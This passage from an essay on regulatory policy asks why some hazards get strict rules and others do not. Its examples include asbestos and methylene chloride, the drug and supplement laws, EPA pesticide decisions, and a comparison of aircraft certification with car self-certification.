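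The law has had a larger effect on other substances. For OSHA's first two years, Congress let it adopt existing federal and industry standards without the usual procedure. In 1971 it adopted several hundred exposure limits this way, most of them from a list that industrial hygienists had published in 1968. To replace any of these limits, OSHA has to show a significant risk and a feasible remedy. In 1989 it tried to tighten or add limits for 376 substances in a single rule, but a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not made its case for each substance separately. Most of the 1971 limits still apply, so a worker's protection against a particular chemical depends partly on whether OSHA has had time to revisit its limit.

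### Old chemicals and the asbestos ban

TSCA treats new and existing chemicals differently. Before a company can sell a new chemical, it has to notify EPA, which reviews the chemical. Congress let the tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market in 1976 stay there without safety testing. EPA could restrict one of these only if it found that the chemical presented an "unreasonable risk". By 1990, EPA had taken 22 actions to control five substances, according to GAO figures that Rosenthal and colleagues cite.

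New chemicals still face much stricter rules. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) counted only 13 cases in the first half of 2026 in which EPA found that a new substance or use was not likely to present an unreasonable risk. In every other review it completed, EPA found that there might be such a risk, which leads to an order with conditions. Reviews are also slow. The law gives EPA 90 days for each, and 571 submissions were waiting at the start of June. A company that invented a solvent today with the same hazards as an old one would probably face restrictions that the makers of the old one do not.

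Asbestos was EPA's test case for the older chemicals. EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule, and in 1989 it banned all but the most essential uses. In 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit unanimously struck down the ban. One reason was that EPA had not quantified many of the health benefits, and the court held that it could not use such benefits as a "trump card" to justify any cost. Another was that EPA had compared a ban only with doing nothing. TSCA at that time required the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection, so the court held that EPA should also have calculated how many lives each milder option would save and what it would cost.

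For the next 25 years, EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that section. The usual explanation is that the cost-benefit test was too hard to meet, because if ten years of work and a 45,000-page record could not justify a ban on asbestos, EPA had no hope with anything else. When Congress amended TSCA in 2016, Democrats' priority was to remove costs from the judgement of whether a risk is unreasonable. In return they accepted wider federal power to override state rules on chemicals. The states had passed more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards by the 2010s, and the industry wanted uniform federal rules instead.

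Rothschild, a law professor at the University of Michigan, studied EPA's archives and concluded that the usual account is wrong. EPA and OMB had argued over whether EPA or OSHA should deal with asbestos, and EPA had refused to quantify all the harms and put dollar values on the benefits. Rothschild argues that EPA already had the information to do this, and that the asbestos ban would have passed a cost-benefit test if EPA had done it. On this view, Democrats gave up state powers for a change that did not solve the problem.

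The argument is persuasive about asbestos, but asbestos is an easy case. Rothschild cites an estimate of more than 40,000 American deaths a year, and researchers have studied the death tolls of few other chemicals so closely. An agency with less evidence could do everything Rothschild recommends and still be unable to show that benefits exceed costs. The second fault the court found was also a real legal obstacle. Having to estimate the cost of every milder alternative before choosing a ban is a heavy burden for any substance, and Congress also removed this "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.

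EPA tried again in 2024 with a ban on the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American industry still used. The challenges went to the Fifth Circuit once more. On November 19, 2026, it dismissed them all because none of the challengers had standing, the right to bring the case (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*). Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that the 2024 rule is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to outlast an appeal. Its survival is poor evidence that the 2016 amendments worked, because the judges never considered whether EPA had justified the ban. The rule also does not cover the asbestos already in American buildings. EPA finished evaluating those "legacy" uses in December 2024, missed the deadline a year later for proposing a rule, and now promises a proposal by June 2027.

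### One solvent, two limits

Methylene chloride is a better test of the amended law. Companies put this solvent in paint removers and glues, among other things. Exposure to it can be fatal, and it can also harm the brain or lead to cancer. OSHA's eight-hour average limit was 500 parts per million from 1971 until 1997, when the agency cut it to 25. It estimated then that a working lifetime at 25 parts per million would cause about 3.6 extra cancer deaths per 1,000 workers, well above its benchmark of 1 in 1,000. OSHA went no lower because it lacked evidence that industry could meet a tighter limit.

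In May 2024, EPA set an eight-hour limit of 2 parts per million under TSCA. This was 12.5 times stricter, and EPA's limit for any 15 minutes, 16 parts per million against OSHA's 125, was almost eight times stricter. If cancer risk falls in proportion to exposure, OSHA's estimate implies this risk at EPA's limit:

*3.6 per 1,000 × (2 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.29 per 1,000, or about 3 in 10,000*

This is only a rough guide to what the lower limit would have achieved, because EPA had newer studies and based its eight-hour limit on liver damage rather than cancer.

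The two statutes explain the gap fairly well. OSHA cannot set a limit lower than is feasible. Under the amended TSCA, EPA must restrict a chemical "to the extent necessary" for it to present no unreasonable risk (EPA 2025, quoting the Act). EPA may consider costs when it chooses among restrictions, but not when it decides whether the risk is unreasonable. One would therefore expect EPA's limit to be lower than OSHA's.

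EPA's limit is no longer in force, however. On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the whole rule, which had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and put the other 13 under strict controls. Some laboratories never had to meet the limit because EPA had extended their deadline to February 2027, according to the industrial hygienists' association AIHA (2025). OSHA's 25 parts per million is again the only federal limit that covers most of the workers concerned.

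EPA had judged the risk of the chemical as a whole, but the court held that it must judge each use separately. Bergeson (2026) notes in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* that EPA itself had found no unreasonable risk in six of the 53 uses in 2020. According to Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, the court also found that EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment was unsupported and conflicted with OSHA's standards. The court also thought that some of the restrictions came too close to demanding zero risk.

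The assumption about equipment could account for most of the gap between the two limits. In a room at 25 parts per million, a worker without a mask breathes the full 25, while one whose mask keeps out nine-tenths of the vapour breathes about 2.5, which is close to EPA's limit. EPA's assumption was too pessimistic for well-run factories. But OSHA's standards do not cover the self-employed, and some employers break them, so it would be just as wrong to assume that everyone wears a mask. The court said EPA must produce evidence of what workers actually do.

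TSCA requires EPA to support its rules with "substantial evidence", which *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) describes as a more rigorous standard than the one in the general law on federal agencies. EPA lost because it had the burden of proof, and workers went back by default to the older limit of 25 parts per million, although nobody had shown that it was safe. In *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, written for the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, Hitchcock (2026) complained that the ruling sent EPA "back to the drawing board" after 12 years of work.

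Rothschild had predicted something like this in 2023, arguing that the problems behind the failed asbestos ban would remain after the cost-benefit test was gone. Congress had removed costs from the judgement of risk, but EPA still lost over its evidence and its treatment of OSHA's rules. The requirement for evidence does not always favour industry, though. In May 2026, another appeals court sent back EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some sources of exposure unregulated. The wording of the statute mattered here too, because TSCA has a separate, stricter section for chemicals that persist and build up in living things, and the court held that under this section low exposure did not justify inaction.

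### Where the wording stops explaining

Agencies applying the same words often reach different results, so a law's wording does not settle how strict a rule is. The Clean Air Act requires an "ample margin of safety" against toxic pollutants, which sounds very strict, but a lawyer for an environmental group testified in 1989 that EPA had used it to regulate only some industrial sources of seven carcinogens. The risks that NRC allowed the public also varied widely from one standard to another. Even within the 2024 asbestos rule, EPA gave interim protection to workers in titanium dioxide plants but not to workers in general chemical production, as the steelworkers' union complained to the Fifth Circuit.

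Agencies with different statutes can also arrive at the same number. FDA and parts of EPA both settled on 1 in a million, although Congress had not written that figure into the laws they were applying. EPA's use of risk assessment grew rapidly in the 1980s, when none of its environmental statutes mentioned the method. The $2 million cutoff that Travis and colleagues found also held for decisions by several agencies under a variety of laws, which would be surprising if each statute dictated its own trade-off.

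Sadowitz and Graham compared programmes and concluded that the mandates Congress gave the agencies do not completely explain the variation in permitted risk. They did not estimate how much the mandates do explain. Rosenthal and colleagues give one reason for the rest of the variation, which is that agencies had very wide discretion because phrases such as "unreasonable risk" have no fixed meaning and courts generally deferred to an agency's reading of them. The Carter administration tried several times to make agencies calculate risks in the same way, but failed.

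Congress could reduce this discretion by writing numbers into the law, and in 1989 both chambers considered bills that would have done so for toxic air pollutants. But the law it passed in 1990 used a risk of 1 in a million only to decide which factories needed further attention, and left EPA to set the standard for them. Courts have since become a tighter constraint, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The wording of a law, as judges read it, may therefore explain more of the differences between agencies in future than it did when these studies appeared.

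Differences in law would not explain why one agency treats similar products differently under the same test. The EPA has ruled on hundreds of pesticide uses under FIFRA's balancing test, and its decisions depended partly on which groups had lobbied it.

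## Do hazards, public alarm or organised interests drive strictness?

Political scientists and economists have three main explanations for why some dangers attract strict rules and others hardly any. The hazard explanation is that governments step in where a danger is serious and markets fail to control it. People who live beside a factory cannot refuse to breathe its smoke, and patients cannot test a pill before swallowing it, so the state sets standards to protect them. The alarm explanation is that governments respond to public fear, so the strictest rules cover the dangers that voters and the press worry about most. The interests explanation is that rules favour the groups best organised to lobby for them. These are often the regulated firms, but unions, environmental campaigners and rival industries also lobby.

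The hazard explanation does not predict strict rules for every large danger. Viscusi (2024), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, points out that markets can fail without exposing people to too much risk, and that a warning often supplies the missing information. A painter who reads on the tin that the vapour is harmful can open a window or buy a different product. The explanation therefore predicts binding limits only where people cannot find out about a risk or cannot avoid it, and warning labels in other cases.

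### Who pays and who benefits

In 1980 the political scientist James Q. Wilson edited a book on nine American regulatory programmes, including those of the FDA, OSHA and the EPA. According to *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), Wilson's main idea was that the politics of a rule depend on who bears its costs and who gets its benefits. Costs and benefits can each fall on a few people or on many, which gives four cases.

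| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name for it | A safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A law that makes everyone in a car wear a seat belt |
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | OSHA's benzene limit, with costs to employers and benefits to their workers |
| Many | A few | Client politics | American fire services, which grew while fires declined |
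| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 |

An essay by the economist Andrei Shleifer in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) discusses fire services. Between 1987 and 2017, the number of fires in the United States fell by 43%, while the number of firefighters rose by 54%. Firefighters now also answer medical emergencies, but Shleifer thinks this saves hardly any lives, mostly because the ambulance usually gets there first. Firefighters' unions defend the jobs, and the cost to each taxpayer is too small to make organising against them worthwhile. Fires also fell steeply in Britain, but there the number of firefighters fell too.

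The drug laws look hard to pass on this scheme, because each manufacturer stood to lose a good deal while each patient gained slightly better protection against an unlikely poisoning. Wilson called this case entrepreneurial because it usually takes somebody who champions the issue, such as a senator or a campaigner, to get the rule adopted. The legal scholar Peter Schuck pointed out that often nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will be distributed, which the scheme does not account for. Wilson did not offer it as a complete theory, and thought a single explanation of regulatory politics about as helpful as a single explanation of disease.

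Capture theory gives more weight to a single cause, organised interests. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The reasoning is that each firm has far more at stake than each customer. Suppose a lax rule saves ten firms $10 million each and costs 200 million customers 50 cents each. The total gain and the total loss are both $100 million, but a customer has little reason to write a letter over 50 cents, while any of the firms can afford a lobbyist.

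Stigler tested the theory on weight limits for trucks, which every American state had by the early 1930s. Heavy trucks damaged roads, but railways also had a motive for limits, because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railways carried freight over longer distances, on which trucks could hardly compete. For four-wheeled trucks, these factors accounted for half of the variation between states, and an extra 100 miles in the average rail haul went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheeled trucks, the farm and railway factors still mattered, but the quality of the roads had no statistically reliable effect, which counts against the view that the limits were there to protect the roads.

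Some firms do ask for strict rules. Lancieri and colleagues mention that Hewlett-Packard pressed for tighter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs. But many safety laws fit Stigler's theory badly. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, notes in the same collection that established drug makers fought the laws of 1938 and 1962 "tooth and nail", although these firms stood to benefit most from them. An advantage for large firms also doesn't prove that they arranged it. The FDA has more data on an old company than on a new one, so it may reasonably trust the old company's products sooner without favouring anyone. Carpenter reports that a model built on this idea matched the FDA's behaviour far better than Stigler's theory did.

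Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory in the 1970s to cover several competing groups, now argues that industries mostly resist new regulation. Once it exists, however, they learn how the agency works and have a large say in what it does. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an agency under industry influence weakens a rule meant to protect the public, and adds that this is hard to prove.

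Organised groups can also keep old rules in place for years. In 1971 Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, blocked a plan to free truck and rail freight from price controls because truckers and their union had frightened House members. A few years later, as president, Ford made the same plan a priority, and within five years it was law. Peltzman, who was on the committee that drew up the 1971 plan, attributes the change to changed circumstances. By the mid-1970s, inflation and railway bankruptcies had made the old system too hard for politicians to defend.

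### Four British risks

Hood and colleagues tested the explanations on four British regimes, covering radon in homes, dangerous dogs outside the home, pesticide residues in food and water, and benzene in outdoor air. They first compared what the British state did with a strict version of the hazard explanation, called the "minimal feasible response" hypothesis. It holds that the state does only the least that will correct a specific failure of markets or civil law, such as a risk that people can learn about or avoid only at great expense.

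Only the regime for dangerous dogs fitted the hazard explanation, and not completely. It fitted because pedestrians cannot choose which dogs are in the street and may get nothing from suing a penniless owner. But public alarm could also explain the regime, since Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991, soon after a series of widely reported attacks. This case therefore cannot separate the two explanations.

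There was more regulation than the hypothesis predicted in some places and less in others. Hood and colleagues used these departures to look for the influence of public opinion and of well-organised groups. They found both, sometimes pushing regulation in opposite directions.

Pesticides in drinking water are a likely example. Hazard cannot explain why the limit is close to zero, but such a limit suits a public that wants no pesticide in its water, whatever the toxicology. Ministers advised suppliers that they need not observe the limit, which served the suppliers' interests. After privatisation the water companies could recover the cost of meeting the limit from their customers, which probably removed most of their reason to resist it.

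Radon shows the opposite mismatch, with evidence of a serious hazard in workplaces but hardly any enforcement. People do not fear a natural gas they cannot smell, and neither employers nor unions took up the issue, so the alarm and interests explanations both predict neglect. Benzene fits the interests explanation fairly well. The British objective for benzene eventually protected people beside busy roads, but it took effect only when officials expected new engines and fuels to meet it anyway, which spared drivers and oil companies most of the trouble.

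*The Government of Risk* extended the comparison to nine regimes, including those for convicted paedophiles and for injuries on local roads. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review*, the book found no uniform British approach and concluded that broad theories such as Ulrich Beck's "risk society" do not fully explain how countries regulate risk. Nine hand-picked cases cannot show how often each explanation holds, but they can rule out any explanation that claims to cover every case.

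### Poisonings and the drug laws

Medicines have some of the strictest rules of any product, and the usual explanation is that disasters led to them. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, describe this "tragedy narrative" as an alternative to capture theory. In this narrative, a dramatic event exposes a danger in an unregulated market, the public is outraged, and politicians pass a law. One of their examples is *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the Chicago meat industry, which eased the passage of the first federal food and drug law in 1906. It is hard to tell whether a disaster causes a law or only determines when it passes.

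In 1937 a Tennessee company sold sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, as a raspberry-flavoured liquid that would appeal to children. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) reports that the mixture killed 105 patients. No law had required the company to test its toxicity before selling it. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938.

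Senator Royal Copeland had introduced the bill in 1933, four years before the deaths. Cavers writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. Its supporters feared that Congress would strip out the provisions they thought essential. By 1937 supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments, but the bill was stuck. The deaths hastened the final vote, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*.

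The outcry over the disaster also led Congress to rewrite the drug provisions to prevent another such accident. Companies now had to send FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it unless FDA objected. Without the 105 deaths, Congress would probably still have passed a law, but later and with weaker control over new medicines.

The 1962 law had less to do with the disaster that preceded it. Thalidomide, a sedative that women also took for morning sickness, had caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. FDA had never approved it, and William S. Merrell, the company that wanted to sell it in the United States, withdrew its application when the danger became clear. Congress nevertheless passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments unanimously. Companies now needed FDA's approval to sell a new drug, whereas before they could go ahead if FDA did not object. They also had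 to prove that the drug worked. *New Rules for New Drugs* objects that efficacy was not the problem with thalidomide.

In an article for the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, Hooper and Henderson argue that FDA's reviewers had not discovered anything, because FDA learned about the birth defects at the same time as the public. They also argue, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, that FDA could have rejected the drug under the 1938 rules. They are right that proof of efficacy would not have helped, but the 1962 law's change of default is easier to defend. Thalidomide stayed off the American market because its application was still pending when the danger came to light. Under the 1938 law, the drug would have gone on sale if the reviewer had done nothing, whereas under the 1962 law a drug stays off the market if the reviewer does nothing.

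Both laws are famous because a disaster came just before them, which makes them a biased sample. A fair test would also include disasters that led to no law and deaths that nobody treated as a disaster. Rothschild cites an estimate that asbestos may kill more than 40,000 Americans a year, yet EPA did not ban the last type in industrial use until 2024. Public alarm seems to depend more on whether people can see the cause than on the number of deaths. The elixir's victims died soon after taking a medicine with a maker's name on the bottle. Workers with asbestos disease usually fall ill decades after breathing the fibres, and a lung cancer caused by radon looks like any other.

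Alarm can also last inside an agency. Wilson observed that officials try above all to avoid a catastrophe, which each agency defines differently. To an FDA official, a catastrophe is approving a drug that turns out like thalidomide, not the deaths of patients who might have lived if FDA had approved a drug sooner. Fear of ridicule has a similar effect. OSHA got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats, and for a booklet that warned farmers about slipping on manure, than for anything important it did. EPA would not seriously consider charging firms for their discharges into water, because opponents would have said it was selling licences to pollute. Wilson thought long rulebooks came more often from this defensiveness than from the hunger for power that critics blame.

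### The supplement law of 1994

FDA regulates vitamin pills and herbal remedies under the same 1938 statute as medicines, but Congress amended that statute in 1994 with the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act. Under the Act, FDA generally has to prove that a supplement presents a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury before removing it from the market. Makers do not have to notify FDA about ingredients that were on sale in the United States before October 15, 1994. For most newer ingredients, they have to send FDA evidence of safety 75 days before the first sale, but they do not need its approval.

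The first ingredient FDA banned under the Act was ephedra, in 2004. Doctors had linked this herbal stimulant, used in slimming pills, to heart attacks, strokes and deaths. A federal judge in Utah partly overturned the ban the following year, and an appeals court restored it in 2006.

Hazard partly explains the difference here, because most vitamins are safer than most prescription drugs and it would be odd to demand the same trials for both. But it doesn't explain how ephedra was regulated. The active substance, ephedrine, was treated as a drug when a company sold it for asthma and as a supplement when the plant went into a slimming pill. The body reacts to the chemical in much the same way in either case, but selling it as a supplement moved the burden of proof from the company to FDA.

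The interests explanation fits the 1994 Act better. The Act is close to Wilson's client politics, since it saved makers money and added a small risk for each of millions of buyers. One of its two main sponsors in the Senate was Orrin Hatch of Utah, where many supplement companies are based. But the industry also had public support, which helped it win. Makers and health-food shops urged their customers to write to Congress, and a great many did, because they wanted to keep buying the products.

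Attempts to tighten the law have met the same resistance. In May 2012 Senators Durbin and Blumenthal proposed requiring makers to register their supplements with FDA, in an amendment to a drug-fee bill recorded in the Congressional Record's *Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act* (2012). The Senate set the amendment aside by a large majority. Registration would have let FDA know which products existed, and it is a far weaker requirement than approval before sale.

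### Nineteen pesticides

The best statistical evidence on organised interests comes from pesticides. EPA weighs the risks and benefits of each pesticide on each crop, so the hazard and the lobbying vary while the law and the agency stay the same. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) covers all the special reviews that EPA completed between 1975 and 1989 of food-crop pesticides that caused cancer in laboratory animals. These reviews covered 19 pesticides and 245 uses, where a use is one pesticide on one crop. EPA cancelled 39% of the uses.

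For each use, they collected EPA's estimates of the cancer risk to workers who mix and spray the pesticide and to people who eat the food. They also recorded how much growers would lose in the first year after a ban and which groups commented on EPA's proposed decision. They fitted a probit model, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

EPA was more likely to cancel a pesticide when the risk to sprayers was higher, and each extra $1 million that growers would lose lowered the probability of cancellation by about one percentage point. A model with fixed risk thresholds, like those that Travis and colleagues had reported, explained the decisions no better than one that simply weighed risks against benefits. EPA banned the fungicide captan on 44 fruits and vegetables even though the cancer risks were very low, presumably because growers would lose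 almost nothing.

The results also imply a price for safety. One extra cancer a year among 10,000 sprayers comes to 35 over a 35-year career, or 3,500 per million. The model gives each lifetime case per million sprayers a weight of 0.00067, and each $1 million of growers' losses a weight of 0.066:

*3,500 × 0.00067 ÷ 0.066 ≈ 35.5, or about $35 million per cancer prevented*

The same calculation for people who ate the food gives $60,000. EPA therefore gave a sprayer's cancer nearly 600 times as much weight as a consumer's. Cropper and colleagues suggest that sprayers counted for more because they are a small, identifiable group and each faces a larger risk. The $35 million figure is rough, with a standard error of about $20 million. It also assumes 10,000 sprayers for each use, and with 100,000 it would be $3.5 million.

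Comments from outside groups had large effects. The table shows the share of uses that EPA cancelled, calculated from averages in the 1992 paper, alongside the estimated effects in Resources' *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation*, a plain-language account of the same study. The estimates hold risks and growers' losses constant.

| Who commented | Cancelled when they commented | Cancelled when they did not | Estimated effect on the probability |
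|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental groups | 59% | 21% | +49 percentage points |
| Growers' organisations | 16% | 42% | −27 percentage points |
| Academics, mostly for growers or manufacturers | 15% | 49% | −19 percentage points |

A comment from environmentalists had nearly twice the effect of one from growers, which counts against capture theory in its simple form. But the study may overstate the influence of both groups. Environmental groups were more likely to comment on pesticides that endangered marine life, so some of their apparent influence may be the effect of the danger itself. Three pesticides also accounted for 74 of the 96 cancellations. If groups lobbied about each pesticide as a whole and not crop by crop, the study has closer to 19 independent decisions than 245. It also couldn't estimate the influence of manufacturers, the best-organised interest, because they commented on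 virtually every decision.

Groups also choose when to comment. Anne Burford, a Reagan appointee whom environmentalists regarded as hostile, ran EPA in the early 1980s. No environmental group commented on any of the 75 pesticide uses decided during her tenure, while growers' organisations made half of all their comments in that period. EPA cancelled 7 of those 75 uses and 89 of the other 170. The mix of pesticides differed, so Burford's arrival cannot explain the whole gap. But a government that discourages one side from taking part may weaken protection without changing the law.

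In the follow-up *Pesticide Regulation and the Rule-making Process*, Cropper, Evans and Ducla-Soares compared EPA's proposals with its final decisions. EPA dropped 45 of the 116 cancellations it had proposed. Its figures on risks and losses often changed between the two stages, but a model with the updated figures predicted only 63% of the final decisions. Adding the comments on the proposals raised this to 79%. A model in which EPA also changed the weight it gave to risks and losses predicted 93%. The implied value of preventing a sprayer's cancer fell from $72 million in the proposals to $35 million in the final decisions. The $72 million figure assumes that EPA had proposed to ban two pesticides that it in fact suspended by emergency order.

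They found no sign that EPA had altered its estimates to justify a reversal. EPA seems to have listened to the people who would pay for the ban and then given their losses more weight. Public comment is meant to allow this, but it can also weaken rules, because the comment period begins only when a proposal has given growers a reason to object.

EPA may later have given consumers more weight. *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides* covers 2,722 uses of older pesticides that EPA reviewed again under the 1996 law that replaced the Delaney Clause for residues. It found that dietary risk influenced the steps EPA took to reduce exposure, for farm workers as well as for people who ate the food.

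### Counting rules

Evidence on nineteen pesticides at one agency cannot show what drives differences between industries. Law and McLaughlin (2021) tried to cover nearly all industries in *Industry Size and Regulation*. They used a database that counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in state rules and estimates which industries each rule applies to. Their 2020 data covered 81 industries in 44 states and Washington, DC.

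Larger industries had more rules. With differences between states and between industries held constant, an industry with 10% more workers had about 0.5% more restrictions, so doubling its workforce would add only about 3.5%. Law and McLaughlin suggest that setting up a regulator costs much the same for a small industry as for a large one, so a state sets one up only when the industry is big enough. Large industries may also be more visible to voters. Neither the average size of workplaces nor the share of workers in large ones made a difference. This counts against the idea that a few big employers shape the rules, although the study did not measure lobbying.

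Most of the variation in restrictions came from fixed differences between industries. Size alone accounted for 6% of it, and adding a separate baseline for each industry raised this to 72%. Law and McLaughlin note that either hazards or organised interests could explain those baselines, so most of the pattern remains unexplained.

The number of restrictions is a poor measure of protection. Religious, grant-making, civic and professional organisations had the most, averaging 9,883 per state. Chemical manufacturers, whose work is more dangerous, had about 5,400. A ban on every cancer-causing food additive might need only one "shall", while a loose rule with many exceptions could contain fifty. The count also includes licensing and paperwork rules, and it omits the federal rules that provide most of the regulation of medicines, aircraft and reactors. It doesn't measure enforcement either, and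 lack of enforcement was the problem with radon.

### How well each predictor holds up

The size of a hazard predicts strictness fairly well within one agency. EPA was more likely to cancel a pesticide that endangered the people spraying it, and the agencies in the 1987 study always acted on the largest cancer risks. Hazard predicts strictness only weakly across sectors, and the strictness of the rules for radon and drinking water doesn't match the hazard in either case.

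Public alarm is a good predictor of when legislatures act, but it predicts little about harms that are slow or hard to trace. In medicines, it also helped decide who has to prove what, and those rules have lasted decades longer than the alarm. The evidence is two drug laws and a handful of British regimes, which is too few cases to measure how strong the effect is.

Organised interests have the largest measured effects, between 19 and 49 percentage points, but these were measured only for 19 pesticides at one agency. The effects run in both directions, so an industry's influence depends on whether anyone opposes it. Stigler's claim that industry as a rule acquires its own regulation does not hold as a general account of safety law. Of the cases here, the supplement Act fits the claim best, but even there the industry needed its customers' help. The size of an industry has a small effect on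 the number of its rules and an unknown effect on their strictness.

If these findings hold more widely, we should find the strictest rules where deaths are sudden, easy to trace and widely reported, and where the industry cannot persuade its customers to defend it.

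## Why is flying regulated more strictly than driving?

Flying and driving are a good test of that prediction because the Department of Transportation oversees both. Its agencies use the same value of a statistical life, now $14.2 million, so something else must explain any difference in the rules.

### Deaths per billion miles

For the decade from 2000 to 2009, the Northwestern University economist Ian Savage (2013), in *Comparing the Fatality Risks in United States Transportation Across Modes*, divided the deaths of drivers and passengers by the miles they travelled. The table sets those rates beside newer ones from official data, converted from USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?*

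| Mode | Deaths per billion passenger-miles, 2000–2009 | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 213 | 306 (2023) |
| Car or light truck | 7.28 | 5.3 (2023) |
| Commuter rail and Amtrak | 0.43 | 0.1 (2023) |
| Urban rail | 0.24 | 1.9 (2024) |
| Bus | 0.11 | 0.9 (2024, public transit only) |
| Airline | 0.07 | 0.03 (2023, including air taxis) |

The apparent rises in death rates for buses and urban rail probably reflect differences in what was counted. Savage included school buses and long-distance coaches, and counted only deaths on board urban trains. The 2024 rates are also based on just 37 deaths.

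Cars killed roughly 110 times as many people per mile as airlines did in Savage's decade, but that ratio depends on a few crashes. Of the 474 airline passengers who died, 251 were on a single flight that crashed in New York in November 2001. Over a later ten-year period, the ratio was 595, according to the National Academies' *Critical Issues in Transportation for 2024 and Beyond* (2024). In January 2025, a PSA Airlines jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*. Americans fly about 770 billion passenger-miles a year, so this crash alone added 0.08 deaths per billion miles to that year's rate. That is more than the airline average for Savage's whole decade, but still about a sixtieth of the car rate.

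Measuring risk by the mile also makes flying look safer than measuring it by the trip, because most of the danger is in taking off and landing, and a flight covers a long distance between the two. The risk per trip can be calculated from Savage's figures. Airlines carried about 7 billion passengers in the decade, so the risk of death was about 1 in 15 million per boarding. At the death rate for cars, a traveller would run the same risk by driving nine miles.

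To compare how strict the rules are, we have to look at what each agency requires, because these death rates also depend on other things. A low rate may come from good rules, careful companies or an easier task, and most road deaths involve how somebody was driving, which no inspection of the car would have changed.

### From drawing board to airline service

A company with a new aircraft design briefs the FAA and applies for a type certificate, the approval of the design. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes the phases that follow. The agency first sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet, and writes special conditions for features that the existing rules don't cover. The company proposes how it will show that the design meets each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA evaluates the plan. FAA staff then check the prototypes and oversee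 the flight tests. The agency issues the type certificate only after verifying that the aircraft meets every requirement.

The type certificate covers only the design. To build copies, the company needs a production certificate, for which the FAA audits its quality system. After that, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the company can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft without proving the design again. An inspector still examines each aircraft, but the inspector may be a manufacturer's employee acting for the FAA.

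Certifying a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years, and oversight continues once the aircraft is flying. The FAA approves airlines' operations and maintenance programmes and certifies repair stations, pilots, mechanics and dispatchers. It says it has "never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft".

Airliner rules also require that any failure that would destroy the aircraft be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 2,000 hours a year flies 2 million hours a year in total, so it should suffer a given failure of this kind no more than once in 500 years.

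### From factory to showroom

No federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale in the United States. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum performance for features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. The U.S. Code (2023) requires makers to certify that their own vehicles comply. *Steering Towards Safety* (2023) explains that NHTSA may buy cars already on the market and test them. If a car fails a standard or has a safety defect, the maker must notify NHTSA, owners and dealers and provide a remedy.

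Aviation and car regulation differ most in how they treat features that nobody expected when the rules were written. For a new aircraft feature, the FAA writes extra safety requirements, called special conditions, before the aircraft carries passengers. A carmaker can sell a new feature first, and NHTSA can act later if crashes reveal a defect. Tesla introduced Autopilot, which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, in 2015. NHTSA began investigating a series of crashes in 2021, and at the end of 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen the checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

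American carmakers deny that their system is weaker. Their lobby group, the American Automotive Policy Council, describes it as trust but verify, and the approval system that many other countries use under United Nations rules as "verify-but-trust". The council argues that makers have a reason to exceed the standard by a margin because NHTSA can pick any new car from any dealer's lot. An approval authority may see only the cars that the maker submits. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how many cars NHTSA tests, and it doesn't apply to hazards that no standard covers.

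European governments require type approval for cars, so self-certification in the United States is a policy choice rather than a necessity. The European Union has less than half as many road deaths per head as the United States, but this is weak evidence for type approval because Americans also drive much further and are less likely to wear seat belts.

### Testing the explanations

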